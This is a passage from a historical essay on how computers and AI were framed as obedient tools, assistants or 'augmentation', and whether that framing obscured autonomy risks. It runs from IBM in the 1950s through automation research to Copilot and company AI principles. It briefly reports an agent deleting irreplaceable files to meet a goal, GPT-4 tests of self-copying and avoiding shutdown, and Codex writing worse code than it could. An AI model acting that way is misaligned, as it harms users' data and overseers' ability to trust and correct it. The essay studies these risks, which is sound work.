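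His checkers program is a poor example of that principle, because it came to outplay him even though he understood the game no better than it did. Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In 1959 he had set aside randomly connected networks that learn from reward and punishment because he considered them less efficient, though he accepted that they should lead to general-purpose learning machines. Modern AI systems owe much more to learning networks than to Samuel's hand-made lists of features, so his reassurance was weakest for the kind of machine that became most important.

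### IBM and the "quick moron"

From the early 1950s, Samuel's employer, IBM, worked to reassure the public that computers weren't about to take over the world's affairs. *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, a chapter on the history of business computing, describes the alarm that IBM faced. In 1949 the consultant Edmund Berkeley published the first popular book on electronic computers, *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*. *Time* asked in 1950 whether man could build a superman, and *Collier's* later asked, "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?"

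IBM also helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy with Katharine Hepburn and Spencer Tracy, and supplied its machines and operators. Tracy's character brings a computer called EMERAC into a broadcasting company's reference library, where the librarians suspect that he wants to replace them. The computer turns out to be very limited. When a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, it malfunctions and has to be fixed with a hairpin. The film shows a machine doing something nobody wanted, but the machine only answers questions and its failure is obvious. An audience could easily laugh at that without learning anything about the cases that worried Wiener.

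The best-known account of IBM's motives comes from Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history *Machines Who Think* and is quoted in National Chengchi University's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*. IBM's sales executives feared that customers would feel too threatened by clever programs to buy the machines, so they made "a deliberate decision to defuse the potency of such programs" by selling the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". The saying that a machine can do only what we tell it to do, which McCorduck traced to Ada Lovelace, became a popular slogan.

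If McCorduck was right, IBM chose a description to change how people felt about computers, which is the kind of evidence we want. However, she wrote about twenty years after the events and relied heavily on interviews with early AI researchers, who had reasons to resent a campaign that belittled their work. An internal sales memo or an advertisement with the "moron" line would be much better evidence, but later writers who repeat the story don't produce one. We can be reasonably confident that IBM reassured its customers, because the *Desk Set* sponsorship and the wider public relations effort also suggest it, but the claim that sales executives deliberately decided to do so rests mainly on McCorduck's account.

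Later retellings have also added to the story. In a trade-press column, *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, Rozek (2014) wrote, without giving a source, that orders for the IBM 701 stopped after the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI, and that IBM then announced it would suspend its AI research. Customers had a more ordinary reason to stop ordering 701s, since IBM had a newer machine, the 704. By Samuel's account, he had moved his checkers program from the 701 to the 704 in 1954.

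IBM did lose enthusiasm for AI. Nathaniel Rochester, who designed the 701, was one of the four people who proposed the Dartmouth conference, and IBM welcomed John McCarthy to its laboratories afterwards. But according to a National Academies Press account, the company's interest then cooled, and an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. The account, which is based on few original records, doesn't connect that report with frightened customers. McCorduck described pressure on IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., from stockholders who wanted to know why the company was wasting money on games. Complaints from stockholders or fear among customers could each make a company withdraw from AI, but only frightened customers would need to hear that computers are stupid.

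The withdrawal was also less complete than it appears in some accounts. Work on checkers and chess continued, according to National Academies Press. According to National Chengchi University's article, Samuel left for IBM's competitors in Europe after the projects stopped, yet in October 1964 Burck still described him as a consultant to IBM's director of research.

IBM also stood to gain from clever machines. According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the company's president, Thomas Watson Sr., predicted that a demonstration of the checkers program would raise the stock price by 15 points, and it did. This anecdote shouldn't carry too much weight, but Samuel did show the learning program on television in February 1956. IBM was willing to impress people with a computer that could learn, though at other times it preferred them to think of computers as harmless.

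### What the public argued about

By 1964 there was plenty of public discussion of computers that a reassuring description could have influenced. Burck grouped people's fears into three kinds: that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to push people into a humiliating, inferior role, and that people would hand over important decisions to them because the answers looked so neat.

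Burck treated the fear of unemployment as a mistake his magazine had already dealt with. He answered the fear of superior machines largely with Samuel's arguments, and wrote in his own voice that a computer's performance depends "at bottom" on the intelligence of whoever instructs it. This is fairly good evidence that the idea of the obedient computer affected a published judgment about risk, because Burck used it as a reason. It doesn't show that IBM's sales campaign affected him, since he had interviewed or read many researchers and Samuel was a sensible person to ask.

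The fear of handing over decisions to computers was taken more seriously. David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had written in *Science* that people were starting to use computers for problems they couldn't properly define themselves. A computer might plot the route of a new highway from physical measurements and ignore how ugly it would be. They also worried that military systems would react too quickly for the people nominally in charge of the judgments to make them. Wiener had made the same point about speed in 1960.

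Burck called their case one-sided and based on "supposition and extrapolation", but accepted that they had a valid point. He replied that military experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a company which left its judgment to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors. Competition does punish some bad decisions, but if the machine's decisions are usually profitable, a firm might lose by insisting on checking them. Competition also would not correct a mistake in a nuclear war in time.

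Burck's list still left out the danger that a very capable machine could pursue the wrong goal. Wiener's war machine could be far better than any general at winning by the rules it had learned and still destroy the country it was supposed to defend. Burck thought that the fear of handing over decisions would become academic if computers ever surpassed human brainpower, because their judgments would then be superior too, but Wiener's example shows why this doesn't follow. Burck opened his article with the sorcerer's apprentice, one of Wiener's examples, and used it to illustrate an ancient fear that man's inventions will overwhelm him. For Wiener, the trouble was that the enchanted broom did as the boy told it and the boy didn't know how to stop it.

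Burck also recorded that many researchers shuddered at the phrase "artificial intelligence" because they thought its human overtones aroused irrelevant emotions. So some of the people building these systems believed in 1964 that a name could affect how the public reacted. The term remained in use despite their worry that it would cause too much alarm.

### An obedient machine and an augmented person

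IBM's campaign mainly presented the computer as obedient, so it is not a clear case of augmentation language hiding the risks of autonomous AI. Saying that a computer does only what we tell it to do describes the machine, while augmentation describes a person who directs the work and can do more with the machine's help. A payroll computer can follow its instructions perfectly and still put a clerk out of a job, in which case it is obedient but doesn't augment the clerk. Licklider, who wanted computers to augment people, expected them to choose their own procedures eventually, so he didn't require strict obedience.

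The ideas of obedience and augmentation often appear together. Engelbart's electronic "clerk" both obeys the architect and extends what he can do, and EMERAC is a dim servant that makes the librarians' work easier. Watson Jr. came closest to stating the augmentation idea on IBM's behalf when he said that its machines should be "nothing more than tools for extending the powers" of the people who use them. Adweek's *A Human Writes This Blog … For Now* takes the quotation from the website of IBM's much later Watson system and gives no date for it, so we can't assume it was part of the 1950s campaign. Still, it easily combines the two ideas, since "extending the powers" describes augmentation and "nothing more than tools" rules out the machine being anything else.

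The idea that computers are obedient is more dangerous than the idea that they augment people, if people believe it too readily, because it implies that a machine won't do anything its makers didn't want. Someone who wants computers to extend human powers can still ask, as Wiener did, whether people will understand a machine in time to stop it. Samuel's reply gave readers a reason to stop asking, and Burck's article suggests that at least one influential journalist found it persuasive.

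Even so, the evidence that IBM reduced public attention is weak. *Science* published Wiener, Samuel, and Johnson and Kobler within a few years of each other, and *Fortune* ran a long article on the subject for businesspeople, who were IBM's customers. There might have been more concern without the campaign, but nobody measured public opinion in a way that would tell us. IBM also aimed the campaign mainly at people who feared for their jobs or status. A librarian who stopped worrying about being replaced by EMERAC may never have worried about a machine pursuing the wrong purpose.

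## 1970s–1990s: automation research, software agents and the risks each noticed

By the 1980s human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, had become a separate field from artificial intelligence, which makes it easier to compare what different researchers worried about. Much of the most useful work on the dangers of human-machine partnership came from outside both fields, from engineers and psychologists who studied automation in industrial plants, aircraft and undersea vehicles.

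### How AI and HCI separated

Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who had spent much of his career alongside AI groups, was puzzled that the two fields had so little to do with each other. In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009) attributes the separation mainly to differences in goals and funding. AI researchers wanted to build a rival to human intelligence. This required expensive machines, paid for by governments that could wait a long time for results. HCI researchers wanted to improve products that were about to reach large numbers of people, and they worked closely with companies that needed results soon.

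AI tended to do well when human-computer interaction (HCI) was struggling, and vice versa. British funding for AI almost disappeared after the critical Lighthill Report of 1973, and the Pentagon's research agency ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975. During the lean decade for AI that followed, companies such as Xerox and IBM set up influential HCI laboratories. Then Japan announced an ambitious AI project in 1981, and American funding returned. The Pentagon promised that its new programme would produce an autonomous land vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a battlefield management system, a mix of autonomy and assistance. By the end of the 1980s, it had spent about $2 billion in 2009 dollars without producing any of the three.

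The fields also had different ideas of what was worth studying. If computers were about to understand speech and outthink people, there was little point in improving menus. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, and that its powers would be "incalculable" a few months after it reached genius level. Grudin read the article as a student and found it reassuring, because AI seemed to offer a way out of the Cold War. Descriptions of very autonomous machines can evidently calm people as well as alarm them.

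HCI researchers focused on people who could choose whether to use a computer, and asked whether a program was easy to learn and pleasant to use. A power-plant operator can't stop using the control system the way someone can stop using a text editor they dislike. The people who studied such operators mostly belonged to an older field, human factors and ergonomics.

Terry Winograd, who became known for an AI program that understood simple English and later moved to HCI, thought the boundary between the fields obscured a deeper disagreement. In *Shifting viewpoints*, Winograd (2006) contrasts a rationalistic orientation with a design orientation and finds both in each field. Roughly, a rationalistic researcher tries to capture what people know and do in a formal model, while a designer tries things out with people and revises them. If he is right, we can infer only a limited amount about how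 researchers thought from the field they belonged to.

Grudin makes an unusually direct connection between calling computers tools and thinking them safe. In 1970 Nicholas Negroponte of MIT argued that computers would be dangerous and unreliable unless they could understand speech. Grudin answers that computers aren't dangerous "as long as they remain tools" under the control of people who understand the context. Automation researchers had already found reasons to doubt that people could always meet this sensible condition.

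### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank wrote their 1978 scale for remotely operated underwater robots. Divers were dying in the North Sea, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do the work alone. The engineers therefore proposed *supervisory control*, in which a person gives a machine a task and then monitors it. An operator using an experimental arm at their MIT laboratory could record a short routine for unscrewing a nut. The arm would turn the nut, pull, check the resistance and repeat until the nut came free. The operator could take over or press a stop button at any time.

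Later researchers usually reproduce a shortened version of the scale, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, do:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
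| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

If the person does not respond, the computer does nothing at level 5, but at level 6, just one step up, it goes ahead. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts without approval, and the levels differ in how much the person finds out. A supervisor at level 8 has to know that there is something to ask about, and at level 9 the computer controls what the supervisor learns. The scale therefore makes it quite easy to see how a helper could become a machine that nobody supervises.

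Many people who cite Sheridan and Verplank's table of automation levels apply it more broadly than the two intended. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. The original three-page table listed the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows showing how each depended on the other. The short version omits most of the human's functions.

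Johnson and colleagues also object that one number mixes up two kinds of autonomy, since a machine may be able to do a whole job without help and still start only when someone orders it to. They add that level 6 seems to require a person who is watching and able to intervene, yet the list of functions includes no command to stop. Such a scale can record that a person has a veto without showing whether she is able to use it.

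### Bainbridge and the operator who has lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the supervisor's job. In the plants she considered, automatic controls ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that only someone who was already controlling the plant could do what this required of the operator.

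An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become a beginner again. She will also have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

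An operator who has to act in an emergency will also know too little about what is happening. People who ran plants manually sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

Telling operators to pay attention doesn't help much. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on a display. Alarms can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Some managers made operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also check a machine less carefully after it has worked well for a long time, which researchers call *automation complacency*. Making a machine more reliable can therefore weaken the human check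 meant to catch its remaining failures.

Even an alert operator may be asked to judge whether a computer's decisions are acceptable, though the company installed it because it makes better decisions than she does. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously. If people had to check a computer's decisions, it should make them by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if this was less efficient. For failures that happen within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

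Bainbridge also saw problems with keeping the computer in an advisory role. She thought operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out what to do themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. In one study she cited, computer help made performance worse because people made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer.

Engelbart had called the human the supervisor of his system, and Bainbridge gave detailed reasons why a supervisor might be unable to supervise. The automatic controls she wrote about had no goals of their own and little freedom to choose what they did, but people can lose control even of machines like these if the person in charge can no longer understand or correct what they are doing. She found these reasons by closely studying how people and machines work together, which is good evidence that people interested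 in partnership can still notice this kind of danger.

Work such as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved. A review three decades after Bainbridge's paper, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she described remained.

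### Weld and Etzioni's careful softbot

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, wrote about how a machine can do harm by obeying an order, a problem close to the one that had worried Wiener. Etzioni had been building "softbots", software robots that carry out tasks on a computer. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. In the paper's other example, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

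"The First Law of Robotics", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, took its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. It warned that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible way of making them safe. An agent could be given a numerical ranking of every outcome, but it might then have to compare every possible plan. Requiring it to prove that each action was harmless would also take far too much computation. Weld and Etzioni instead proposed letting people specify particular things that the agent must not disturb.

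Their stricter instruction, *dont-disturb*, tells an agent not to make a condition false if it was true at the start. Let W₀ be the state of the world before the agent acts, and Wⱼ the state after its jth action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every instance of C and after every action:

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

For the softbot, C could be the condition that each file is either on backup tape or still on the disk. The agent may then delete a file only after copying it to tape. The rule forbids new damage but doesn't require the agent to repair old damage. An agent told to keep all of a user's files private can leave alone a file that is already public. This also means that no set of these instructions can be contradictory, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

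The agent makes a plan by adding actions that help to achieve its goal. Before adding one, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. If there is a conflict, it has four possible responses:

- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the agent isn't causing it and can go ahead.
- Confront: if the effect happens only under some condition, the agent can make sure that the condition is false.
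- Evade: the agent can add a step that keeps the constraint satisfied despite the effect.
- Refuse: otherwise it must drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the agent considers deleting paper.tex, a file with no backup. Disavowing won't work because the file still exists, nor will confronting, because the delete command removes the file unconditionally. The agent can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or it can refuse to delete it and look for something else to remove. If it finds no safe way to free the space, it should refuse the person's request.

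A weaker instruction, *restore*, lets the agent make a temporary mess, because the condition has to hold only at the end of the plan. For example, an agent that has to decompress a file before printing it should compress it again afterwards. The agent may ignore *restore* if it conflicts with what the person asked for, so protecting the files comes first, the request second and tidiness third. Weld and Etzioni's planner works out how to achieve the goal and then adds the cleanup. Because it doesn't reconsider its original choice, it may leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided.

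Each check takes time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. Finding a safe plan can take much longer, and in some cases the search might never end.

The guarantee also rests on very strong assumptions. The agent must know everything relevant about the initial state, every action must have predictable effects, and nobody else may change anything. On a shared computer, other users break the last condition all the time. Someone also has to think of each constraint in advance, so a user who protects her files but forgets about her running programs leaves the programs unprotected. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged most of these limits. They didn't claim to have found the right way to represent harm, and they considered the assumptions of a static world and complete information the most important ones to weaken.

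Their paper is much closer to modern concern about autonomous AI than most HCI research of the time. The softbot is an assistant because it carries out a person's request, but they concentrated on what else it might do along the way. They also explained why obedience isn't enough, though IBM's reassurance in the 1950s had wrongly relied on it.

### Shneiderman, Maes and the feeling of control

Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist who helped establish HCI, published a short article about agents in the same year as Weld and Etzioni. Grudin lists a later version, *How Might People Interact with Agents*, among the works that connected the two fields. Norman was concerned about safeguards and privacy, but also about whether people would feel in control and have realistic expectations of what agents could do. Making agents safe and making users feel in control are different problems, because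 a user can feel in control of a program that is about to delete the wrong file.

The best-known argument about agents took place in 1997, when Ben Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences. Shneiderman had coined the term *direct manipulation* for interfaces in which people point at things on a screen, see the results immediately and can undo them. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. In them, Shneiderman described a display of about 4,700 young offenders' cases, arranged by age and by how long each had waited for a decision on treatment. Some odd yellow lines on the display looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests from one county, made on the same day and all processed together. Shneiderman thought it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate every such pattern that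 a person can spot in a tenth of a second.

Maes replied that Shneiderman was choosing examples with tidy data and professional users. She said the web was disorganised and always changing, and ordinary people had too much to keep track of. She wanted software that learned a user's interests, took the initiative and kept working while the user did something else. She called it an "agent" to emphasise that it could act on the user's behalf, as a travel agent does, but avoided "autonomous agent" and "intelligent agent" because she thought those terms caused even more problems.

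One of her systems, Kasbah, could buy and sell second-hand goods. A user might tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only towards the end of two months. The agent would then negotiate without anyone approving each offer. This gave it considerable autonomy, but the price limit kept the likely damage small even if the user never checked on it.

Maes denied that delegation meant giving up all control. She compared it to having her car repaired: she didn't know exactly how her mechanic would fix it, and didn't mind as long as the job got done. She admitted that she would never learn about cars this way, but thought this was fine while a mechanic was available. Her reasoning works for cars and probably for choosing films, but it works badly in the automated plants Bainbridge described, where the operator who has lost the skill is also the one who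 must take over when the machine breaks down.

Shneiderman said that responsibility was his central concern, and that words such as "agent", "smart" and "intelligent" misled designers into leaving out important things. He offered no measurements of this effect, but he told a story about his camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent because it focused automatically. A colleague used it to photograph one of the debates, and nearly all the pictures came out blurred because the camera had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining how it worked, but also blamed the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer. The example is trivial, but it includes an unwanted automatic action, a user who noticed too late, and uncertainty about who was responsible.

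Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the debate's billing suggested. Maes said that agents still needed good direct-manipulation interfaces, and that users must understand their agents and never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he could have written her last slide himself. The organisers' press release (ACM, 1997) summarised his side as saying that agents work autonomously while most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment", and presented the dispute mainly as one about what users would like. User satisfaction doesn't answer Weld and Etzioni's separate question about what an agent might damage.

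### Horvitz's threshold

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed combining automated services with direct manipulation. In a *mixed-initiative* system, either the person or the computer can take the next step. His main example was LookOut, a scheduling program that could estimate from an email whether its reader wanted to arrange a meeting, and then do nothing, ask, or start filling in the calendar.

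Horvitz's rule for choosing is to compare the expected value of each option. Suppose that acting is worth +1 if the user wants it and −4 if she doesn't, and that waiting is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants the action, then:

value of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

The expected value of acting is greater than 0 only when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is greater than 0.8. A program that is 75% sure should therefore wait, even though it is probably right, because an unwanted action does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good.

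The program can also ask the user whether she wants help. Suppose asking is worth +0.6 if she does, since answering takes her a moment, and −0.4 if she doesn't. The program should then do nothing when p is below 0.4, ask when p is between 0.4 and 0.9, and act when p is above 0.9. Being able to ask raises the threshold for acting from 0.8 to 0.9, because the program no longer has to choose between guessing and doing nothing.

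Small changes to these values can make an assistant much more autonomous. Suppose the version that can't ask reads 100 emails. It is 90% sure that the user wants a meeting in 20 of them, 60% sure in 30, and 20% sure in the other 50. With a threshold of 0.8, it acts on 20 emails and makes about two mistakes. If the developer lowers the penalty for an unwanted action to 1, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the program acts on 50 emails and makes about 14 mistakes. Its abilities are the same, and the company can still call it an assistant.

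This is a clear way to think about a calendar, but the rule doesn't provide its most important numbers. Someone has to set the penalty for an unwanted action at 4, and a company that wants its product to look helpful may choose a lower figure than its users would. The probabilities also have to be accurate. If users become complacent and stop correcting mistakes, a program that learns from their behaviour may count their silence as approval and raise its estimate of how likely they are to want its actions.

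The simple calculation also treats all unwanted actions as equally bad, whether the agent opens a window that the user can close or sends an email that she can't take back. A developer could assign different penalties, but only for consequences he has thought of. The user may also want the result but not the side effects, as with Weld and Etzioni's deleted files. And the calculation considers one action at a time. If an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being wanted, there is only about a 35% chance that the user wants all ten.

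### Did the word "agent" make unwanted action easier to discuss?

HCI researchers mostly worried about whether users could understand and predict their software, and about who was responsible for the results. Bainbridge worried that supervisors couldn't do their jobs. Weld and Etzioni worried about the damage an agent could cause while following an order. Good's question about how to control a machine much cleverer than its makers played little part in this work. Much of the reason was the limits of the technology. Weld and Etzioni noted that Asimov's robot brain was still out of reach, and used a simple planning program instead.

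The word "agent" may have helped draw attention to the risks. Weld and Etzioni started from the idea of something that acts in the world and soon turned to what it might do by mistake. Maes chose the word because it suggested acting for someone, and then had to answer the objection that her users would lose control.

But researchers had discussed unwanted action without it. Wiener wrote about learning machines and Bainbridge about automatic controls. Weld and Etzioni cited Nancy Leveson's 1986 survey of software safety and pointed out that many ordinary programs already asked users to confirm before deleting all their files. Those messages mainly protect people from their own mistakes rather than the computer's, but they show that designers had noticed the danger of destructive commands. Unlike most software, the softbot could also delete files by itself, which would raise questions about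 deletion whatever its makers called it.

The closest thing to a test of whether the wording mattered was a name change at Maes's own company, which recommended music and films. Agents, Inc. became Firefly, and Shneiderman reported that he couldn't find the word "agents" in its website's description of the system. Maes insisted that an agent was still at work, watching users' preferences and making suggestions. Nobody seems to have recorded whether customers asked different questions after the name changed, and a bad film recommendation would have given them little reason to worry.

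## 2011–2024: assistants, copilots and company statements about augmentation

Apple brought software that takes orders in ordinary speech to a mass market in October 2011, when it built the voice assistant Siri into the iPhone 4S. Over the next twelve years companies sold increasingly capable AI as an assistant or a copilot. Several published principles saying that AI should augment people, and one of them, IBM, explained why it preferred that language.

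### From a soldier's servant to Siri

Siri grew out of military research. In the early 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon agency where Licklider had once run the computing office, asked SRI to investigate a "personalized assistant that learns" to help commanders and their staff manage information. SRI called its project CALO, for Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. *Calo* is also Latin for a soldier's servant. According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), DARPA had the team build an office assistant because about 20 universities were taking part and the office was the one setting everybody understood.

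SRI's *Artificial intelligence: CALO* puts the whole programme at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers. The researchers wanted assistants that could reason, learn from experience, explain their actions and "respond robustly to surprise". HuffPost reports that CALO would learn by watching its user, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Tracing Siri's DNA to Carnegie Mellon* (2011) adds that it would anticipate the user's needs. An assistant that anticipates needs has to decide when to act on a guess, a problem Horvitz had worked through for calendars.

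Siri was much more modest. Two SRI managers, Bill Mark and Norman Winarsky, had studied why people used so few data services on their phones and concluded that the services were too hard to use. They combined this finding with CALO's idea of an assistant. SRI spun Siri off in 2007 and Apple bought it in April 2010, according to SRI's *Siri*. Popular Science's *Apple's New iPhone Assistant is a Voice-Activated DARPA Spinoff* (2011) described the iPhone version as letting people ask questions and give commands in natural language. Siri did almost nothing until somebody spoke to it, but people called it an "assistant", the same word they used for the research system that was meant to watch and anticipate.

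Winarsky connected Siri to Engelbart, whose original concept he described as "human augmentation". He admitted that Engelbart had meant a different kind of augmentation, and that much of Siri automated processes Engelbart had never conceived of. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* describes HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as having a "somewhat sinister side", and presents CALO as a chance to build one of the more positive visions of an assistant. Choosing a more positive vision is not a safety measure, but in 2011 there was little need to guard against Siri behaving like HAL.

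### Copilot, the name and the products

GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and called it "your AI pair programmer". It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested a line or a whole function without being asked, and the programmer could accept it, ignore it or look at alternatives. Copilot didn't run the code, and nothing entered the file until the programmer accepted it, so it would sit at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. GitHub told users that they were in charge and should test what they accepted.

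The name "Copilot" implies that the user is in charge, but also that the program could take over, as a human copilot can land the plane if the captain collapses. It is a strange name for GitHub's program, which couldn't check whether its own suggestions worked.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, announced in March 2023, extended the Copilot name to Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Users could ask it to draft a document from notes, summarise a long email thread or list what people had agreed in a meeting. Microsoft said that users would decide what to keep, change or discard, and that the software would sometimes be "usefully wrong".

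OpenAI had released GPT-4, the model behind the product, two days earlier. In the accompanying system card, a document about the model's tests and risks, OpenAI reported that outside testers had examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and had found it ineffective at these tasks. OpenAI published this in the same week that another company wrote about the model's help with email.

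This comparison comes close to keeping the system the same while varying the description. But a system card is meant to cover risks and a product announcement to attract customers, so genre could explain the difference in content. The product also differed somewhat from the model, because software that can only put text into a document for someone to review has fewer ways to do harm than a model with access to a server.

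In 2021, a research paper again discussed a risk that was not the focus of the product announcement. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the OpenAI paper on Codex, Chen and colleagues discussed misalignment, in which a model is capable of doing what the user wants but doesn't do it. When they gave Codex a prompt containing subtle bugs, it tended to write worse code than it could, and the gap grew as the models got larger. GitHub used Codex in its "pair programmer", but the launch announcement was mainly about saving programmers time.

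### Eight statements compared

Public statements of principle are somewhat fairer to compare than product announcements, because their writers usually mean to address risk. The table below includes two statements each from IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, to show whether each organisation stays consistent, and one each from Google and the American Medical Association (AMA). These are prominent documents chosen to cover the main descriptions of AI in these years, not a random sample.

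Microsoft's two statements are an essay by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, published in *Slate* in June 2016 as *The Partnership of the Future*, and the 365 Copilot announcement. IBM's are *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems*, a paper by Banavar, its chief science officer for cognitive computing, and *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, a set of principles that SwissCognitive reposted in *Cognitive Computing* in February 2017. OpenAI published its charter in April 2018 and *Introducing Superalignment*, about controlling AI much smarter than people, in July 2023. Google's AI principles and the AMA's policy on "augmented intelligence" both date from June 2018.

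| Statement | Description of AI | Risks named | The system's own unintended actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, June 2016 | A partner designed "to assist humanity" | Bias, loss of privacy and dignity, unintended harm | Yes, briefly: people must be able to undo unintended harm |
| Banavar for IBM, September 2016 | "Augmented intelligence" | Misuse, bias, loss of privacy, attacks, misaligned values, emergent behaviour | Yes |
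| IBM, early 2017 | Intended "to augment human intelligence" | Lack of trust, misuse of clients' data, lack of skills | No: IBM calls independent agency unrealistic |
| OpenAI, April 2018 | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Harmful uses, concentrated power, a race with too little time for safety | Only by implication, in a promise to make such systems safe |
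| Google, June 2018 | Technology under "appropriate human direction and control" | Unfair bias, loss of privacy, weapons, surveillance, unintended results | Yes |
| AMA, June 2018 | "Augmented intelligence" in an assistive role | Bias, unequal care, loss of privacy, unclear liability | No |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | "Your copilot for work" | Mistakes in drafts, exposure of a company's data | Only wrong answers |
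| OpenAI, July 2023 | Superintelligence | Loss of control, disempowerment, extinction | Yes, this is the main subject |

Five of the statements describe AI as a partner, a copilot or augmentation, and only two of them clearly include the system's own unintended actions. We would expect roughly this result if augmentation language drew attention away from such actions. However, replacing one or two documents could change the count, and the statements' writers all had other reasons for choosing their topics. The AMA, for instance, represents doctors, who have good reason to worry about liability. A year later it adopted a policy on who should be liable when autonomous AI fails, while still calling the field augmented intelligence.

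Even a set this small can show that a pattern isn't universal. Nadella and Banavar both wrote about partnership and also raised unintended behaviour. Of the eight texts, OpenAI's charter most openly makes autonomous AI its goal, yet it says little about what such a system might do wrong.

### IBM's reasons for saying "augmented"

Banavar's paper is the most valuable document here because in it a senior IBM scientist gives the reason for the company's choice of words. He wrote that the biggest obstacle to "quelling the general anxiety" about AI was perhaps semantic. The term "artificial intelligence" suggested machines that replicate human thought, so IBM and others preferred "augmented intelligence" or "cognitive computing". The paper is stronger evidence than the story about IBM calming its customers in the 1960s, which depends on later recollection.

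He also thought the new name was more accurate, and he still discussed unwanted behaviour when using it. He said it was essential that machines' values match those of humans, both in systems that collaborate with people and in autonomous ones. He wrote that engineers could set the values down as rules, which gives tight control but handles uncertainty badly, or a system could learn them by observing people, though it might misinterpret what it saw. He wanted people to keep testing products after they were in use, because combining data from separate systems could produce "emergent behaviors".

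Banavar was less careful about more general AI. Under the heading "Myth and misunderstanding", he described artificial general intelligence as an autonomous, self-aware system with every human ability, including consciousness, and said that science was at a very early stage of understanding it. IBM also paired autonomy with consciousness in its principles a few months later, saying that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". But autonomy and consciousness are very different. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could delete a user's files without being conscious, so linking the two makes autonomy sound much further away than it is.

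This sentence is the clearest case from the period of a company using augmentation to dismiss the risk of autonomous AI. IBM first said its purpose was to augment people. It then said its position rested on science as well as principle, and the science it offered was a prediction that systems wouldn't act independently. Another IBM document defines augmentation as enhancing human intelligence "rather than operating independently of, or replacing it". This definition assumes the conclusion, since defining a product as dependent on people doesn't prevent it from operating independently.

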